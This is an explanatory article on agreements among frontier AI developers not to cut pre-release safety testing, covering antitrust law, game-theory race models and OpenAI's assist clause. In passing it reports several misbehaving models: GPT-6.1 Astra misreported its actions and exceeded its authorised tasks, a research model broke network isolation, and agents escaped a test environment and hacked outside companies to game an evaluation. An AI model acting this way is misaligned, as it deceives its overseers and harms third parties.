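# Agreements among AI developers not to undercut one another on safety testing

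## What a non-undercutting agreement is

A non-undercutting agreement is a promise among rival AI developers not to gain time or advantage by testing a new model less than an agreed minimum. The rivals are frontier developers, companies that build general-purpose AI models at or near the highest capability yet reached. They include OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, Anthropic, which makes Claude, and Google DeepMind, which makes Gemini. These companies sell similar products to many of the same customers, and each could reach the market sooner by spending less time on checks. The agreement is a safety standard, but lawyers have taken an interest in it because it is also a pact between competitors.

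### What developers test, and why it takes time

Pre-deployment testing means the checks a developer runs before it releases a model. Testers measure dangerous capabilities, such as the ability to help someone build a biological weapon or break into a computer network. They look for misbehaviour, such as a model going beyond its assigned task or misreporting what it did. They also attack the safeguards, which are the filters and trained refusals meant to keep users from the dangerous capabilities, to see how easily they fail. Before OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, it ran a simulation on more than 54,000 internal tasks from Codex, its coding tool, and found that Astra received roughly half as many flags for the more serious kinds of misbehaviour as the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol.

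Safety test results can determine whether a developer releases a model. Under the rules in OpenAI's *GPT‑4o System Card* (2024), the company rated risks as low, medium, high or critical, and it could deploy a model only if its rating after safeguards was medium or below. If the rating was still critical after safeguards, the company could not develop the model further.

Much of safety testing is hard to speed up. Ordinary prompting may understate what a determined misuser could get out of a model, so testers sometimes fine-tune the model first, training it further on specialised material to bring out its capabilities. This requires custom datasets and outside experts. Human evaluators have to be booked and paid. The model worth testing is the finished one, which exists only at the end of development. Testing an earlier version (a "checkpoint") saves weeks but leaves later changes unexamined.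 If a test finds a problem, the developer has to add safeguards and test again, so nobody can predict how long the whole process will take.

But being first is valuable. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, says US frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). If a company with a two-month lead spends eight more weeks on testing, it loses nearly all of the time in which customers who want the most capable model can get it only from that company. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) calls the commercial "race to the bottom" very real and writes that Anthropic has at many points given up revenue or a good part of its lead for its mission. Amodei is praising his own company, but the losses he describes are plausible.

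### Shorter testing in 2024 and 2025

The public evidence that developers have cut testing to release sooner comes mostly from press reports about OpenAI. In July 2024 a Washington Post story, carried by the Sun Journal, described the launch of GPT-4o that May. OpenAI had promised the White House a year earlier that it would test new models rigorously, and GPT-4o was its first major opportunity to apply its new framework for catastrophic risks. The company sent out invitations to the launch party before the tests began, and testers compressed the evaluations into a single week to meet a launch date its leaders had set. Three people familiar with the matter said members of the safety team felt pressured to hurry.

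OpenAI disputed part of this. A spokesperson said the company "didn't cut corners", had run extensive internal and external tests, and had held back some multimedia features to continue its safety work. A member of the testing team said one week had been enough for the tests. He added that the company had agreed to launch an earlier, already tested version if the results were alarming. He also conceded that the timing had been "squeezed" and that the team had resolved not to do it that way again.

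According to The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development*, the Financial Times reported in April 2025 that OpenAI's testers had had six months for GPT-4 but only days for o3, a much stronger model. People involved described less thorough tests and too few resources. The newspaper also reported that OpenAI had run its promised tests of fine-tuned models for dangerous misuse only on older, less capable systems, and that it sometimes tested checkpoints rather than final models, which a former technical employee called bad practice. OpenAI answered that the checkpoints were nearly identical to the final models and that automation had made testing more efficient. Johannes Heidecke, its head of safety systems, said the company had found a good balance between speed and thoroughness. In February 2025, OpenAI had also launched its Deep Research tool before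 publishing the safety report on it, according to a timeline in Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief*.

The claim that rivalry caused this rests on anonymous insiders at one company. The 2024 story describes a deadline and commercial pressure, but its sources do not tie the date to any competitor. The 2025 sources said OpenAI wanted faster releases to keep pace with Meta, Google and xAI. Elapsed time is also a rough measure of how thorough testing is, since a week of well-automated testing may find more than a month of improvised work. Still, automation does not explain why OpenAI did not run the fine-tuning tests on its newer models, and its concession about GPT-4o strongly suggests that the launch date squeezed the time for testing.

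### Models held back in 2026

Frontier developers do not always release models on schedule. On 7 August 2026, the year after those reports, OpenAI said it was slowing the release of Astra because it could not rule out that the model had reached the "critical" level of cyber capability. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) suggested that this could be the first time a frontier laboratory had committed to slowing one of its own models over cyber concerns. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its internal policy on severe risks, already required it to pause development at that level. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) noted that Anthropic, OpenAI's closest rival, judged in the same days that it did not need to pause its own most capable models as long as it kept to the safeguards in its risk report.

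OpenAI then shelved GPT-6.1 Astra in late September, having planned to release it in October. Internal tests had found more deceptive behaviour than in its predecessor, according to Rai (2026), *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*. In some tests the model did not accurately disclose its actions, and it tended to go beyond its authorised tasks without checking back. Saachi Jain, by then head of safety systems, said it "didn't quite meet the bar", according to NPR's *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns, as industry faces pressure* (2026). OpenAI released the next Astra model, GPT-6.2, on 17 November, according to Exame's *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas* (2026). That was between two and seven weeks later than the October release planned for GPT-6.1.

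This case also shows that the length of testing is only part of the problem. OpenAI's tests had worked, but the company still had to decide whether to act on a bad result. A rule setting the result a model must reach before release would have settled that decision, but a minimum testing period would not have.

At the end of November, Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models and moved the start of training for its next model from November to January, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. Amodei wrote of "costly delays", but Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that the shares jumped on the news. The jump counts against the assumption that markets always punish delay, though a share price on one day reflects what investors expect and cannot show how many customers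 a company will lose over the following months.

These decisions weaken the claim that competition makes restraint impossible, but they do not show that restraint puts a developer at little disadvantage or that it will last. OpenAI paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after an internal research model broke through its network isolation, according to unwire.hk's *Anthropic、OpenAI 開發中模型 實力太強難以控制 員工憂無法安全推出* (2026). The company later said the pause had a "real competitive cost". It also said that it was making major safety decisions without knowing whether rival laboratories followed comparable standards, as NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) reported. A non-undercutting agreement is meant to provide that knowledge and some assurance.

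### The definition and its boundaries

An arrangement is a non-undercutting agreement if it has three features. First, at least two rivals make a promise to each other, whether or not they write it down. Second, the promise concerns the conditions of testing or release, such as a minimum number of weeks, a list of required tests, or a result that a model must reach. Third, each party's duty depends on the others' compliance, so a developer may stop waiting if a rival ships early. Otherwise, the developer would have to keep testing while the rival that broke the agreement took the customers.

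Anthropic's pause in November lacks the first feature, because no rival committed to anything in return and Anthropic may end the pause when it likes. Axios noted that Anthropic had once committed to pausing training if a model's capabilities outran the company's ability to control them, and that it rolled back that commitment in February 2026. A pledge can also be one-sided even if it refers to competitors, as the assist clause in OpenAI's 2018 charter does. OpenAI promised to stop competing with, and start assisting, a safety-conscious project that came close to building human-level AI, but no other company took on a duty under that clause.

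Similar policies can also spread without any promise. Amodei says that Anthropic encourages this by asking new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice attracted them, and that those companies then tend to take an interest in it. A company that adopts the practice this way is imitating Anthropic, and can drop it without breaking a promise.

Sharing safety information involves more cooperation among developers but restricts them less. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, has run several information-sharing efforts, according to Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration*. A member that learns about a dangerous flaw from a competitor can still release its own model immediately.

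A general slowdown restrains developers more than a non-undercutting agreement does. In 2026 over 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a petition, "Pacing the Frontier", which urged Washington to back an international framework that could throttle AI development. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* reported that signatories from four of the companies said no laboratory could realistically slow down alone. Pacing in this sense means deliberately slowing the growth of capabilities so that safety work can keep up. A non-undercutting agreement leaves each developer free to train as fast as it can and sets a condition only on release. In practice the two overlap only partly. If every release waits eight weeks, every model arrives eight weeks late, but the interval between one model and the next need not grow. Capabilities grow more slowly only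 if testing delays work on the next model.

The last related arrangement is a legal requirement, which binds even companies that would never have agreed to it and keeps binding each one when another cheats. Two proposals published on 30 November 2026 show the difference. Amodei wants legislation under which public agencies or licensed third parties would test models and could block their training or deployment. OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman want the laboratories to agree on limits, with proof of adequate safeguards before anyone passes a capability threshold. Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* notes that they do not say who would verify compliance or what would follow a breach. Their proposal is so far a call for common standards. It would become a non-undercutting agreement if the laboratories exchanged promises on testing or release and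 a breach by one freed the others from theirs.

Three invented cases show where the line runs. Call the two laboratories Ash and Birch.

Suppose an AI developer, Ash, publishes a policy of testing every model for eight weeks before release. A rival, Birch, reads it and publishes the same policy without contacting Ash. The two companies have not made an agreement. If Birch cuts its testing to three weeks next spring, it may have misled the public, but it hasn't broken a promise to Ash. There is still no agreement if each policy adds that the company will keep to eight weeks as long as its rivals do, since each company made its promise alone. But the more closely the companies respond to each other in such statements, the easier it becomes to argue that they have an understanding.

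If Ash and Birch exchange their test results every month, the arrangement is mutual. It may also be conditional, if Ash stops sending results when Birch does. But it sets no conditions on testing or release, so Birch can release a model the day after reading an alarming result from Ash.

Two AI developers, Ash and Birch, promise each other that neither will release a model with less than eight weeks of testing, and that if one breaks the promise, the other is no longer bound by it. This is a non-undercutting agreement. Suppose Birch would otherwise test for three weeks. Ash would then expect to fall five weeks further behind if it tested for eight. Under the agreement, both test for at least eight weeks, so neither loses ground to the other. The agreement sets only the length of testing, so a laboratory could fill the eight weeks with weak tests, but it still meets the definition.

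### Where antitrust law comes in

Antitrust law, called competition law in most other countries, forbids some agreements between competitors. A company may generally decide by itself to delay a product, but agreeing on the delay with a rival can break the law. In the United States, Section 1 of the Sherman Act prohibits agreements in restraint of trade. Courts condemn some of these outright and weigh the harms and benefits of others. The promise between Ash and Birch deprives customers of the chance to get Birch's model five weeks sooner. Ash wants the promise for that very reason, so a court would examine the same feature that makes the arrangement useful. According to a Just Security analysis, coordinated limits on release could resemble a restriction of output, which is among the things antitrust law treats most harshly. Its writers helped to develop a legislative remedy and have a stake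 in the problem being serious, but the risk of litigation is real. Stan (2026), in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, reported that four consumers had sued, alleging from public statements alone that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Elon Musk's SpaceXAI had agreed to slow AI. That November, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) asked its contributors whether the law should treat such coordination as ordinary safety cooperation or as conduct that needs special protection.

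## Why each developer might test less than all would prefer

Ash and Birch's promise is useful only if each, acting alone, would test less than the two would choose together. In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019), Askell, Brundage and Hadfield argued that AI companies could easily end up in that position. All three worked at OpenAI at the time.

### The argument, premise by premise

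Testing delays revenue, and a bad result may even lead a developer to abandon a product.

The delay from testing matters more if the first release wins customers. A company that releases early can make switching inconvenient for its users and secure scarce chips, data and researchers before its rivals do. Askell and colleagues note that companies also have a reason to hurry when they are competing to stay ahead from month to month, with no finish line.

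Part of the harm from a bad release falls on people other than the developer. A car with faulty brakes, for example, can injure a pedestrian. The manufacturer has a financial reason to consider that harm only to the extent that it leads to lost sales, lawsuits or fines.

A developer in this position stops testing when it would lose more from another week of testing than it would gain. If every developer does this, none gets ahead, and all of them release riskier models than they would have if they had cooperated. Askell and colleagues call this a collective action problem, in which everyone would do better if all cooperated, but each expects to do better by not cooperating.

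The argument also requires that some of the harm fall on rival developers. A disaster at Birch might frighten Ash's customers or lead to strict regulation of the whole industry, so both companies have a reason to agree. If all the harm fell on the public, both might be happy with brief tests. So even if everyone kept the agreement, the companies would have chosen the amount of testing that suits them, which may be less than the public would want.

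Askell and colleagues point out that a price war is a collective action problem too. The sellers would all earn more if none cut prices, but customers gain from the cuts. Antitrust law deliberately keeps sellers in that position. Anyone who wants the law to treat testing differently has to show that customers and the public lose when developers compete to test less.

### Ash and Birch in numbers

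We again assume that a full test takes eight weeks and a brief one takes three. The table shows what each lab earns from one release, minus the harm the lab itself suffers, in arbitrary units. Ash's figure comes first.

| | Birch tests fully | Birch tests briefly |
|---|---|---|
| **Ash tests fully** | 6, 6 | 2, 8 |
| **Ash tests briefly** | 8, 2 | 4, 4 |

If Birch tests fully, Ash earns 8 from a brief test and 6 from a full one. If Birch tests briefly, Ash earns 4 from a brief test and 2 from a full one. Ash therefore earns 2 more from a brief test whatever Birch does, which makes brief testing what economists call a dominant strategy. Birch faces the same choice, so both test briefly and earn 4, although each would have earned 6 if both had tested fully. This is the prisoner's dilemma, and a promise alone does not solve it, because each lab still gains 2 by breaking its word.

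Now suppose the labs sign an agreement that charges 3 to any lab that undercuts a complying rival. Undercutting then brings 5 instead of 8. If Birch tests fully, Ash now does best to test fully too, which brings 6 instead of 5. If Birch tests briefly, Ash still does best to test briefly, which brings 4 instead of 2. The outcomes where both labs test fully and where both test briefly are therefore stable, since neither lab can do better by changing course alone. Economists call this an assurance game, because each lab will cooperate if it is sure enough that the other will.

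If Ash believes that Birch will test fully with probability p, a full test earns Ash 2 + 4p on average and a brief test earns it 4 + p, so the full test is better only if p is above two thirds. If Ash puts the chance at 60 per cent, it will run only a brief test, even though it would much rather that both labs tested fully.

Askell and colleagues list five things that make cooperation more likely, and all five appear in this calculation: more trust (p), a larger gain from mutual cooperation (the 6), a smaller loss for a lab that cooperates alone (the 2), a smaller gain from undercutting (the 8) and a worse result when every lab cuts testing (the 4).

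### Repeated releases and late detection

Developers release models repeatedly, so the prospect of losing future cooperation can replace the penalty. Suppose each of two developers tests fully until it sees the other cut its tests, then tests only briefly in every later round. Let w be the weight a developer gives to profit in the next round compared with profit now. w is low if a developer is impatient or doubts that there will be a next round on similar terms.

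A lab that cheats gains 2 immediately but then earns 4 instead of 6 in every later round. If the lab values each round at w times the one before, those later losses total 2w/(1 − w) in present value. They at least equal the gain of 2 if w is 0.5 or more.

If Birch notices the cheating one round late, Ash earns 8 twice before the punishment starts. Ash's gain is then 2 + 2w and its later losses are worth 2w²/(1 − w), so cooperation holds only if w² is at least 0.5, which means w must be at least about 0.71. If Birch notices two rounds late, w must be at least about 0.79.

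This is the main case for verification. Faster detection has the same effect as greater patience, and an agreement can provide for inspections but cannot make a company patient. Ordinary impatience would rarely push w below 0.7 when releases are a few months apart. But w might well be that low for a company that expected one developer to pull decisively ahead soon, and Askell and colleagues accept that very rapid progress would make development more like a game played once. Detection also needs to be accurate, because if Ash wrongly concludes that Birch has cheated, full testing ends for both. Askell and colleagues see value in some forgiveness for this reason.

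### A lab outside the agreement

Suppose there is also a third lab, Cedar, which signs nothing and always tests briefly. In each round, Cedar takes customers worth 1 from any lab that tests fully, and none from a lab that releases as quickly as Cedar does. Ash and Birch now earn 5 each when both comply. A lab that undercuts the other still earns 8, and both still earn 4 if both test briefly. A lab that cheats therefore gains 3 and loses only 1 in each later round, so w has to be at least 0.75, or about 0.87 if cheating is detected one round late. The penalty of 3 no longer deters cheating either, because a lab that cheats and pays it earns 5, the same as if it had complied.

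If Cedar takes 2 from each complying lab, Ash and Birch earn 4 whether they both test fully or both test briefly, so they gain nothing from the agreement. How many labs can stay outside an agreement before its members stop benefiting depends on how many customers those outsiders can take, so a small lab with a much weaker model may not matter.

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, modelled a similar question about the speed of research. Three labs choose how much of their computing power to spend on making their models more capable. When they race, each spends 50 per cent, and the chance of a catastrophe is 75 per cent. If one lab cuts its spending to the level that would be best for all three together, its rivals cut theirs only to 35 per cent, and the risk falls to 57 per cent. If all three are held to that level, the risk falls to 6 per cent. Gan took the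 75 per cent figure and several other inputs from a published scenario, so the comparison illustrates a mechanism and does not estimate a real risk.

### Formal models of AI races

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents an early model, still used by later writers, in which several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest c − s wins. Its AI then works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is enmity, or how much the team minds losing.

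Suppose no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. If a team lowers its safety level s by a tiny amount x, its chance of winning rises by x/μ, and winning instead of losing is worth s times e. But it also raises the chance of disaster by x if it wins, and with n teams it wins one time in n. Each team therefore chooses s = μ/(en), or full safety if that number is above 1. With two teams and μ = e = 1, each team chooses s = 0.5 and the chance of disaster is one half. Adding a third team raises it to two thirds. If there are only two teams and they mind losing half as much (e = 0.5), both choose full safety and the risk disappears.

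In this model, the risk is higher when teams know each other's capabilities. In the two-team example, it rises from one half to two thirds. The leader knows exactly how far ahead it is and sets its safety at that lead divided by e, so a leader that is barely ahead takes almost no precautions.

Fudenberg and Koh (2026) conclude in favor of verification in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*. In their model, two profit-seeking firms continuously adjust their speed while safety knowledge advances at a fixed rate. Whenever the more capable firm gets ahead of safety knowledge, both firms risk a disaster that would end their profits for good. If the risk is low, the firms race. If it is high, they can keep pace with safety knowledge, and constant racing is no longer stable. In between, racing and restraint are both stable, as in the assurance game. In one example, a firm with a small lead over a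 rival that keeps racing would earn 0.3448 per unit of its initial profit by racing too, and 0.3396 by slowing down. It would slow down if it expected the rival to do the same after catching up.

Fudenberg and Koh then consider the case where firms can hide their progress until they deploy a model. In the middle range of risk, restraint lasts only if this delay in disclosure is short enough, because a firm that cheats builds up a lead before its rival can react. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that outside evaluators working inside the companies could shorten the delay.

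The two models reach different conclusions because teams in Armstrong and colleagues' model choose only once. A team can use what it learns to decide how much safety to give up, but it cannot punish anyone later, whereas firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model can. The kind of information also matters. Ash needs to know whether Birch completed its tests, and an inspector might be able to confirm that without revealing how capable Birch's model is.

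In Gan's model, labs devote much of their computing power to capability research only when there is a prize for arriving early and each lab ignores some of the harm its own research causes. Under both conditions, they use 50 per cent of their computing power this way. The share falls to 0.33 per cent if the prize is removed, and to 3.1 per cent if the prize remains but each lab counts all the harm it causes. A lab that counts only a third of the harm in effect triples the weight it gives to every benefit of speed, including the prize. Gan set the strength of the prize to produce the 50 per cent result, so his figures do not measure how strongly real customers reward speed.

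Gan also found that when he made every lab raise its spending on safety from 5 to 25 per cent of its computing power, the labs raised their capability research from 50 to 75 per cent, and the risk fell only from 75 to 54 per cent. Safety research is different from testing before release, but Ash and Birch could similarly offset part of the benefit of testing by speeding up their capability research, because their promise does not limit how fast they train.

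Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, a preprint from KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute, asked when two states would choose to pause work on superintelligence, meaning AI that greatly exceeds people at almost all economically relevant work. Four quantities decide the answer: the gap between the two states, the advantage of winning, the cost of losing control of the AI, and the uncertainty about whether anyone can build it. The model has four types of outcome:

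- **Safe Harmony:** both states pause, because the possible catastrophe outweighs any gain from racing.
- **Preemption:** both race, because each fears a rival's victory more than a catastrophe.
- **Trust:** both would rather pause together than race together, but each fears pausing alone.
- **Subversion:** the leader pauses, and the state behind races to overtake it.

Ash and Birch start in something like Preemption, and the penalty moves them to Trust. Suppose the two states are level, winning brings the greatest possible advantage, and uncertainty is low (0.1 on the preprint's scale). Under the preprint's formulas, Trust then applies when a disaster is between about 1.6 and 8.9 times as bad as winning safely is good. If the advantage of winning falls to 0.7 of its maximum, the lower limit drops to about 0.8 times. So when winning brings less advantage, an agreement becomes possible among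 players who fear disaster less.

The preprint has not passed peer review, and the Future of Life Institute has called for a ban on superintelligence. The preprint also models states that choose once between racing and pausing, whereas companies choose how much to test each release, under laws that a government can change.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) is more pessimistic. It treats the disaster as a loss that both players suffer, and finds that this loss cancels out when each player compares moving first with waiting. Fear of the rival then determines the choice. The loss should not cancel out if one player's restraint makes the disaster less likely, as the case for testing assumes.

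There is also a little evidence from people. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) asked pairs of participants to choose repeatedly between safe and unsafe development. According to *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026), which reuses the game, a safe choice moves a player forward by 1 and an unsafe choice by 1.5, but players who choose unsafe development can lose all their earnings at the end. Participants turned to unsafe development when they fell behind. Fernández Domingos and Han did not find the difference they had predicted between levels of risk. A laboratory game cannot show how a company's board will behave, but the result suggests that developers are pressured more by a rival's lead than by a calculation of their own risk.

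### Whether private incentives already suffice

In the example, if a brief test carried a penalty of more than 2 whatever the rival did, each lab would always test fully, and Ash and Birch would need no agreement. People who think private incentives suffice are in effect claiming that lawsuits and the loss of reputation and customers already impose a penalty that large.

Customers can punish a developer for carelessness only if they can detect it. Askell and colleagues doubt that they can, because buyers cannot inspect a complex model, just as passengers cannot inspect aviation software. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) adds that customers may care more about features and performance than about safety. However, *Operational Agency* (2026) observes that large technology companies increasingly advertise their safety measures, which suggests that some buyers do care.

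Competition can even raise safety. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models one company that supplies a language model and several competing firms that build products on it. The competing firms generally invest more in safety than would maximise the industry's profit, so a pact among them might well reduce safety. The supplier may invest too little, because others receive part of the benefit. Frontier developers resemble the supplier, though many also sell directly to the public. Because the model has only one supplier, it cannot show what happens when several race.

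The case for relying on private incentives is weakest when outsiders are harmed. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes such harm as a typical market failure and warns that a developer that delays a release for more testing may lose market share to a less cautious one. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its agents had escaped a locked test environment and, as Axios reported, hacked at least two outside companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs, to score higher on a cybersecurity evaluation. The technology investor David Sacks says liability already accounts for the cost of such misbehaviour. Aditya Sinha, in a column for The New Indian Express, replies that the agents attacked third parties, and that customers' choices do not reflect those parties' losses. The attack happened during a test, so more testing would not by itself have prevented it, but it does show that outsiders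 can bear the losses.

Liability can cover some of this harm, because victims can sue. But a lawsuit comes after the damage, and a company cannot pay more than it owns, so it may give too little weight to the risk of a very large disaster. Insurance might partly address these problems. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) argues that compulsory cover could raise the minimum level of safety, since insurers do not have to choose between safety research and faster products. The effect would depend heavily on the liability rules, and *Operational Agency* reports that insurers struggle to price AI risks.

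Drug companies also race to market but rarely compete by cutting safety tests. *The AI Risk Spectrum* attributes this to strict approval rules, heavy liability, reputation and buyers who prefer proven medicines. The comparison shows that competition on safety testing can be prevented, though largely through regulation that AI developers do not yet face. Private incentives to test are probably strongest for faults that paying customers notice quickly, and weakest for rare disasters that hit outsiders. If so, an agreement would help most with tests for dangerous capabilities, and developers have little need for one on everyday quality.

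### Slack and misjudged intentions

A leader may be able to test fully without any promise from its rivals. Askell and colleagues concede that being first is sometimes worth little, because a later entrant can copy the pioneer's research, learn what customers want and wait for the rules to become clear. In Armstrong and colleagues' model with public information, a team that is far enough ahead takes every precaution. OpenAI and Anthropic both held models back in 2026 without an agreement. But when leads are as short as Amodei describes, the leader can spare only a few extra weeks for testing.

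The developers may also misjudge one another. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, suggests that each lab may believe it is more careful than its competitors and conclude that it should keep going. He also reports Anthropic's statement that it would expect to slow down or pause if other leading developers verifiably did the same. Anthropic is describing an assurance game, since a company in a prisoner's dilemma would do best to race ahead while the others waited. However, a company that intended to cheat could make the same statement.

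Past behaviour does not show whether the companies are in a prisoner's dilemma. In 2023 the Future of Life Institute published a letter calling for a six-month pause in training. Tens of thousands of people signed it, but no lab paused. Felstead's explanation is that no lab could be confident the others would follow, but labs in a prisoner's dilemma would have kept training even if they had been confident. What an agreement must contain depends on which situation the companies are in. If most developers share the preference Anthropic describes, reliable information about one another's testing might be enough. If they are in the prisoner's dilemma that Axios described, a lab that learned its rivals were testing fully would have an incentive to test less and release first.

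## Promises that depend on what rivals do

A developer can tie its conduct to its rivals' conduct without an agreement by publishing a promise that takes effect, or lapses, when a rival takes a specified action. Such a conditional commitment generally falls outside Section 1 because the company makes it alone, and the company can usually change it alone too. In 2018, OpenAI promised to give way to a careful rival. In 2025, it reserved the right to relax its safeguards if a careless rival released a system first. Anthropic said in June 2026 that it would expect to slow down if its competitors did, and by November it had slowed down a little without waiting for them.

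### The assist clause

In its charter, OpenAI said it feared the last stage of work on artificial general intelligence (AGI) would become a race with no time for precautions. The charter defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work. OpenAI promised that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI before OpenAI did, it would stop competing with that project and start assisting it.

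The model by Armstrong and colleagues gives this idea some support. In that model, a leader that knows its position gives up precautions only because another team is close behind. If the only close rival drops out, the leader can take every precaution and still finish first.

OpenAI's charter does not say how to judge whether a project is "value-aligned" or "safety-conscious". The natural reading is that the project must share OpenAI's mission of making AGI benefit all of humanity, but people disagree about which companies do. Anthropic presents itself as a careful laboratory, yet a coalition organised by the Center for AI Safety declared that it is not a safe lab, according to *Same Song, New Ticker*, an essay on the technology blog Tech Trenches. The charter names no outside judge, so OpenAI would presumably decide for itself whether to give up its own business. The clause also does not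 apply when the leading project is reckless, which is when a race is most dangerous. OpenAI had good reason to leave that case out, since helping a reckless project could make matters worse.

The phrase "comes close" in OpenAI's charter is just as open to interpretation. The charter suggests that a typical trigger might be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years", but forecasters disagree about such chances. If three of them put a rival's chance at 35, 45 and 60 per cent, OpenAI could cite the average, about 47 per cent, and keep competing, while a critic could cite the highest and demand that it stop. Later events would not settle the argument, because something with a 60 per cent chance fails to happen four times in ten. OpenAI could also choose a different trigger, since it called this one only a typical condition that might apply.

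The words "before we do" limit when such a promise applies. If two labs, Ash and Birch, each have a 60 per cent chance of building AGI within two years, both are close, but neither is clearly going to get there first, so Ash could keep competing without breaking the promise. If both labs had published the clause without those words, each would owe the other its help.

OpenAI's charter leaves the specifics to "case-by-case agreements", so it doesn't settle what help the other project would get, who would control the finished system or whether OpenAI would stop selling ChatGPT. The other project would have to accept the terms, and it might not want the help. Such an agreement would also raise the antitrust problem that a one-sided promise avoids, because two competitors would be agreeing that one of them would stop competing.

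It is hard to see who could enforce the clause in court. Courts usually enforce a promise for someone who gave something in return or relied on it, and OpenAI made this promise to no particular company. The charter describes OpenAI's primary fiduciary duty as a duty to humanity, which gives no particular person an obvious right to sue. In practice, staff, donors and journalists would probably enforce the clause by embarrassing the company if it broke the promise.

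By the summer of 2026, Anthropic had plausibly met the conditions. In June, its *When AI builds itself* reported that Claude had succeeded at 76 per cent of the most open-ended coding tasks staff gave it in May, up 50 percentage points in six months. Another copy of Claude judged the results. If the length of tasks AI systems could complete kept growing at the same rate, they could do work in 2027 that takes a person weeks. Someone extrapolating from those figures could put the chance of AGI within two years above one half.

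OpenAI could answer that coding is a small part of economically valuable work, and that Anthropic reported that Claude still fell well short of people in choosing which goals to pursue. It could also point out that the leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart, so Anthropic was not clearly going to reach AGI first. This last answer is the strongest, but a company could give it in almost any close race, and OpenAI wrote the clause because it feared a close race.

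### The principles of April 2026

In *Our principles*, published on 26 April, Altman (2026) set out five principles for OpenAI: democratisation, empowerment, universal prosperity, resilience and adaptability. The assist clause is not among them. The nearest passage is under resilience, where Altman expects periods when OpenAI will need to work with governments, international agencies and "other AGI efforts" until they have sufficiently solved serious safety problems, "before proceeding further with our work".

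Altman's statement is weaker than the charter's assist clause in two ways. It says what he expects to happen, not what OpenAI commits to do, and it has OpenAI continuing its own work after the collaboration, whereas under the clause OpenAI would stop competing. The statement is also broader, because the other developers do not have to be ahead of OpenAI or share its values. It could therefore apply to a close race among several companies, where the assist clause is least useful. A joint pause to solve a safety problem is also closer to a non-undercutting agreement than one company dropping out to help another would be. But the essay does not specify, even tentatively, what would trigger the pause, and it does not say who would decide when the problem is solved.

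Altman promised in the same essay that OpenAI would be open about when, how and why its principles change, but he did not mention the assist clause or explain its absence. OpenAI still had the charter on its website in late June, two months later, so it had not clearly withdrawn the promise to assist.

One respectable reason to drop the assist clause is that it would have the most capable companies pool their efforts behind one project, which would concentrate power in whoever ran it. Altman's first principle is to resist such concentration. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November 2026, Altman and Brockman wrote that they want many companies to succeed and do not want a race that produces a sole winner. That is hard to reconcile with a promise to help one project win. However, OpenAI has not given this as its reason, and a company that had simply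 become unwilling to give way to a rival would also have dropped the clause.

### Permission to relax safeguards

In April 2025, OpenAI updated its Preparedness Framework to say that it "may adjust" its requirements if another frontier developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards (*Our updated Preparedness Framework*, 2025). Fortune (2025) reported criticism of this provision the next day.

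OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets requirements for models that could cause severe harm, which it defines as the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. A model reaches the "high" level if, for example, it can give a novice meaningful help in creating a known biological threat. OpenAI must have safeguards that sufficiently reduce the risk before it releases such a model.

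OpenAI set four conditions on any relaxation of its safeguards. It would first rigorously confirm that the risks in the world had changed, publicly acknowledge that it was adjusting, assess that the adjustment did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and still keep its safeguards at "a level more protective".

The clause is based on marginal risk, the risk that one more model adds to what is already there. Suppose Birch releases a model that gives anyone detailed help with a known pathogen. A would-be attacker could use that model, so Ash's strict refusals would stop almost nobody but still hinder biologists with legitimate questions. Ash could relax them without making the world much more dangerous.

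This argument is weaker if Birch's model is expensive, unavailable in some countries or a little less capable than Ash's. It also does not apply to harm a model causes by its own misbehaviour. If Birch's agents break into other companies' computers, further break-ins by Ash's agents do just as much additional damage. The marginal-risk argument is therefore reasonable for some safeguards against misuse but poor for the controls that keep a model from acting outside its instructions.

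The public acknowledgement is probably the most useful of the four conditions, because outsiders can see whether OpenAI has met it. The assessment of overall risk is less reassuring, because five developers could in turn each accept a 2 per cent increase in risk as too small to be meaningful, raising the total by about 10 per cent without any of them breaking its rule. The promise to stay more protective is also weak if it means more protective than the careless rival, as the context suggests, because almost any safeguards would meet it if that rival had none.

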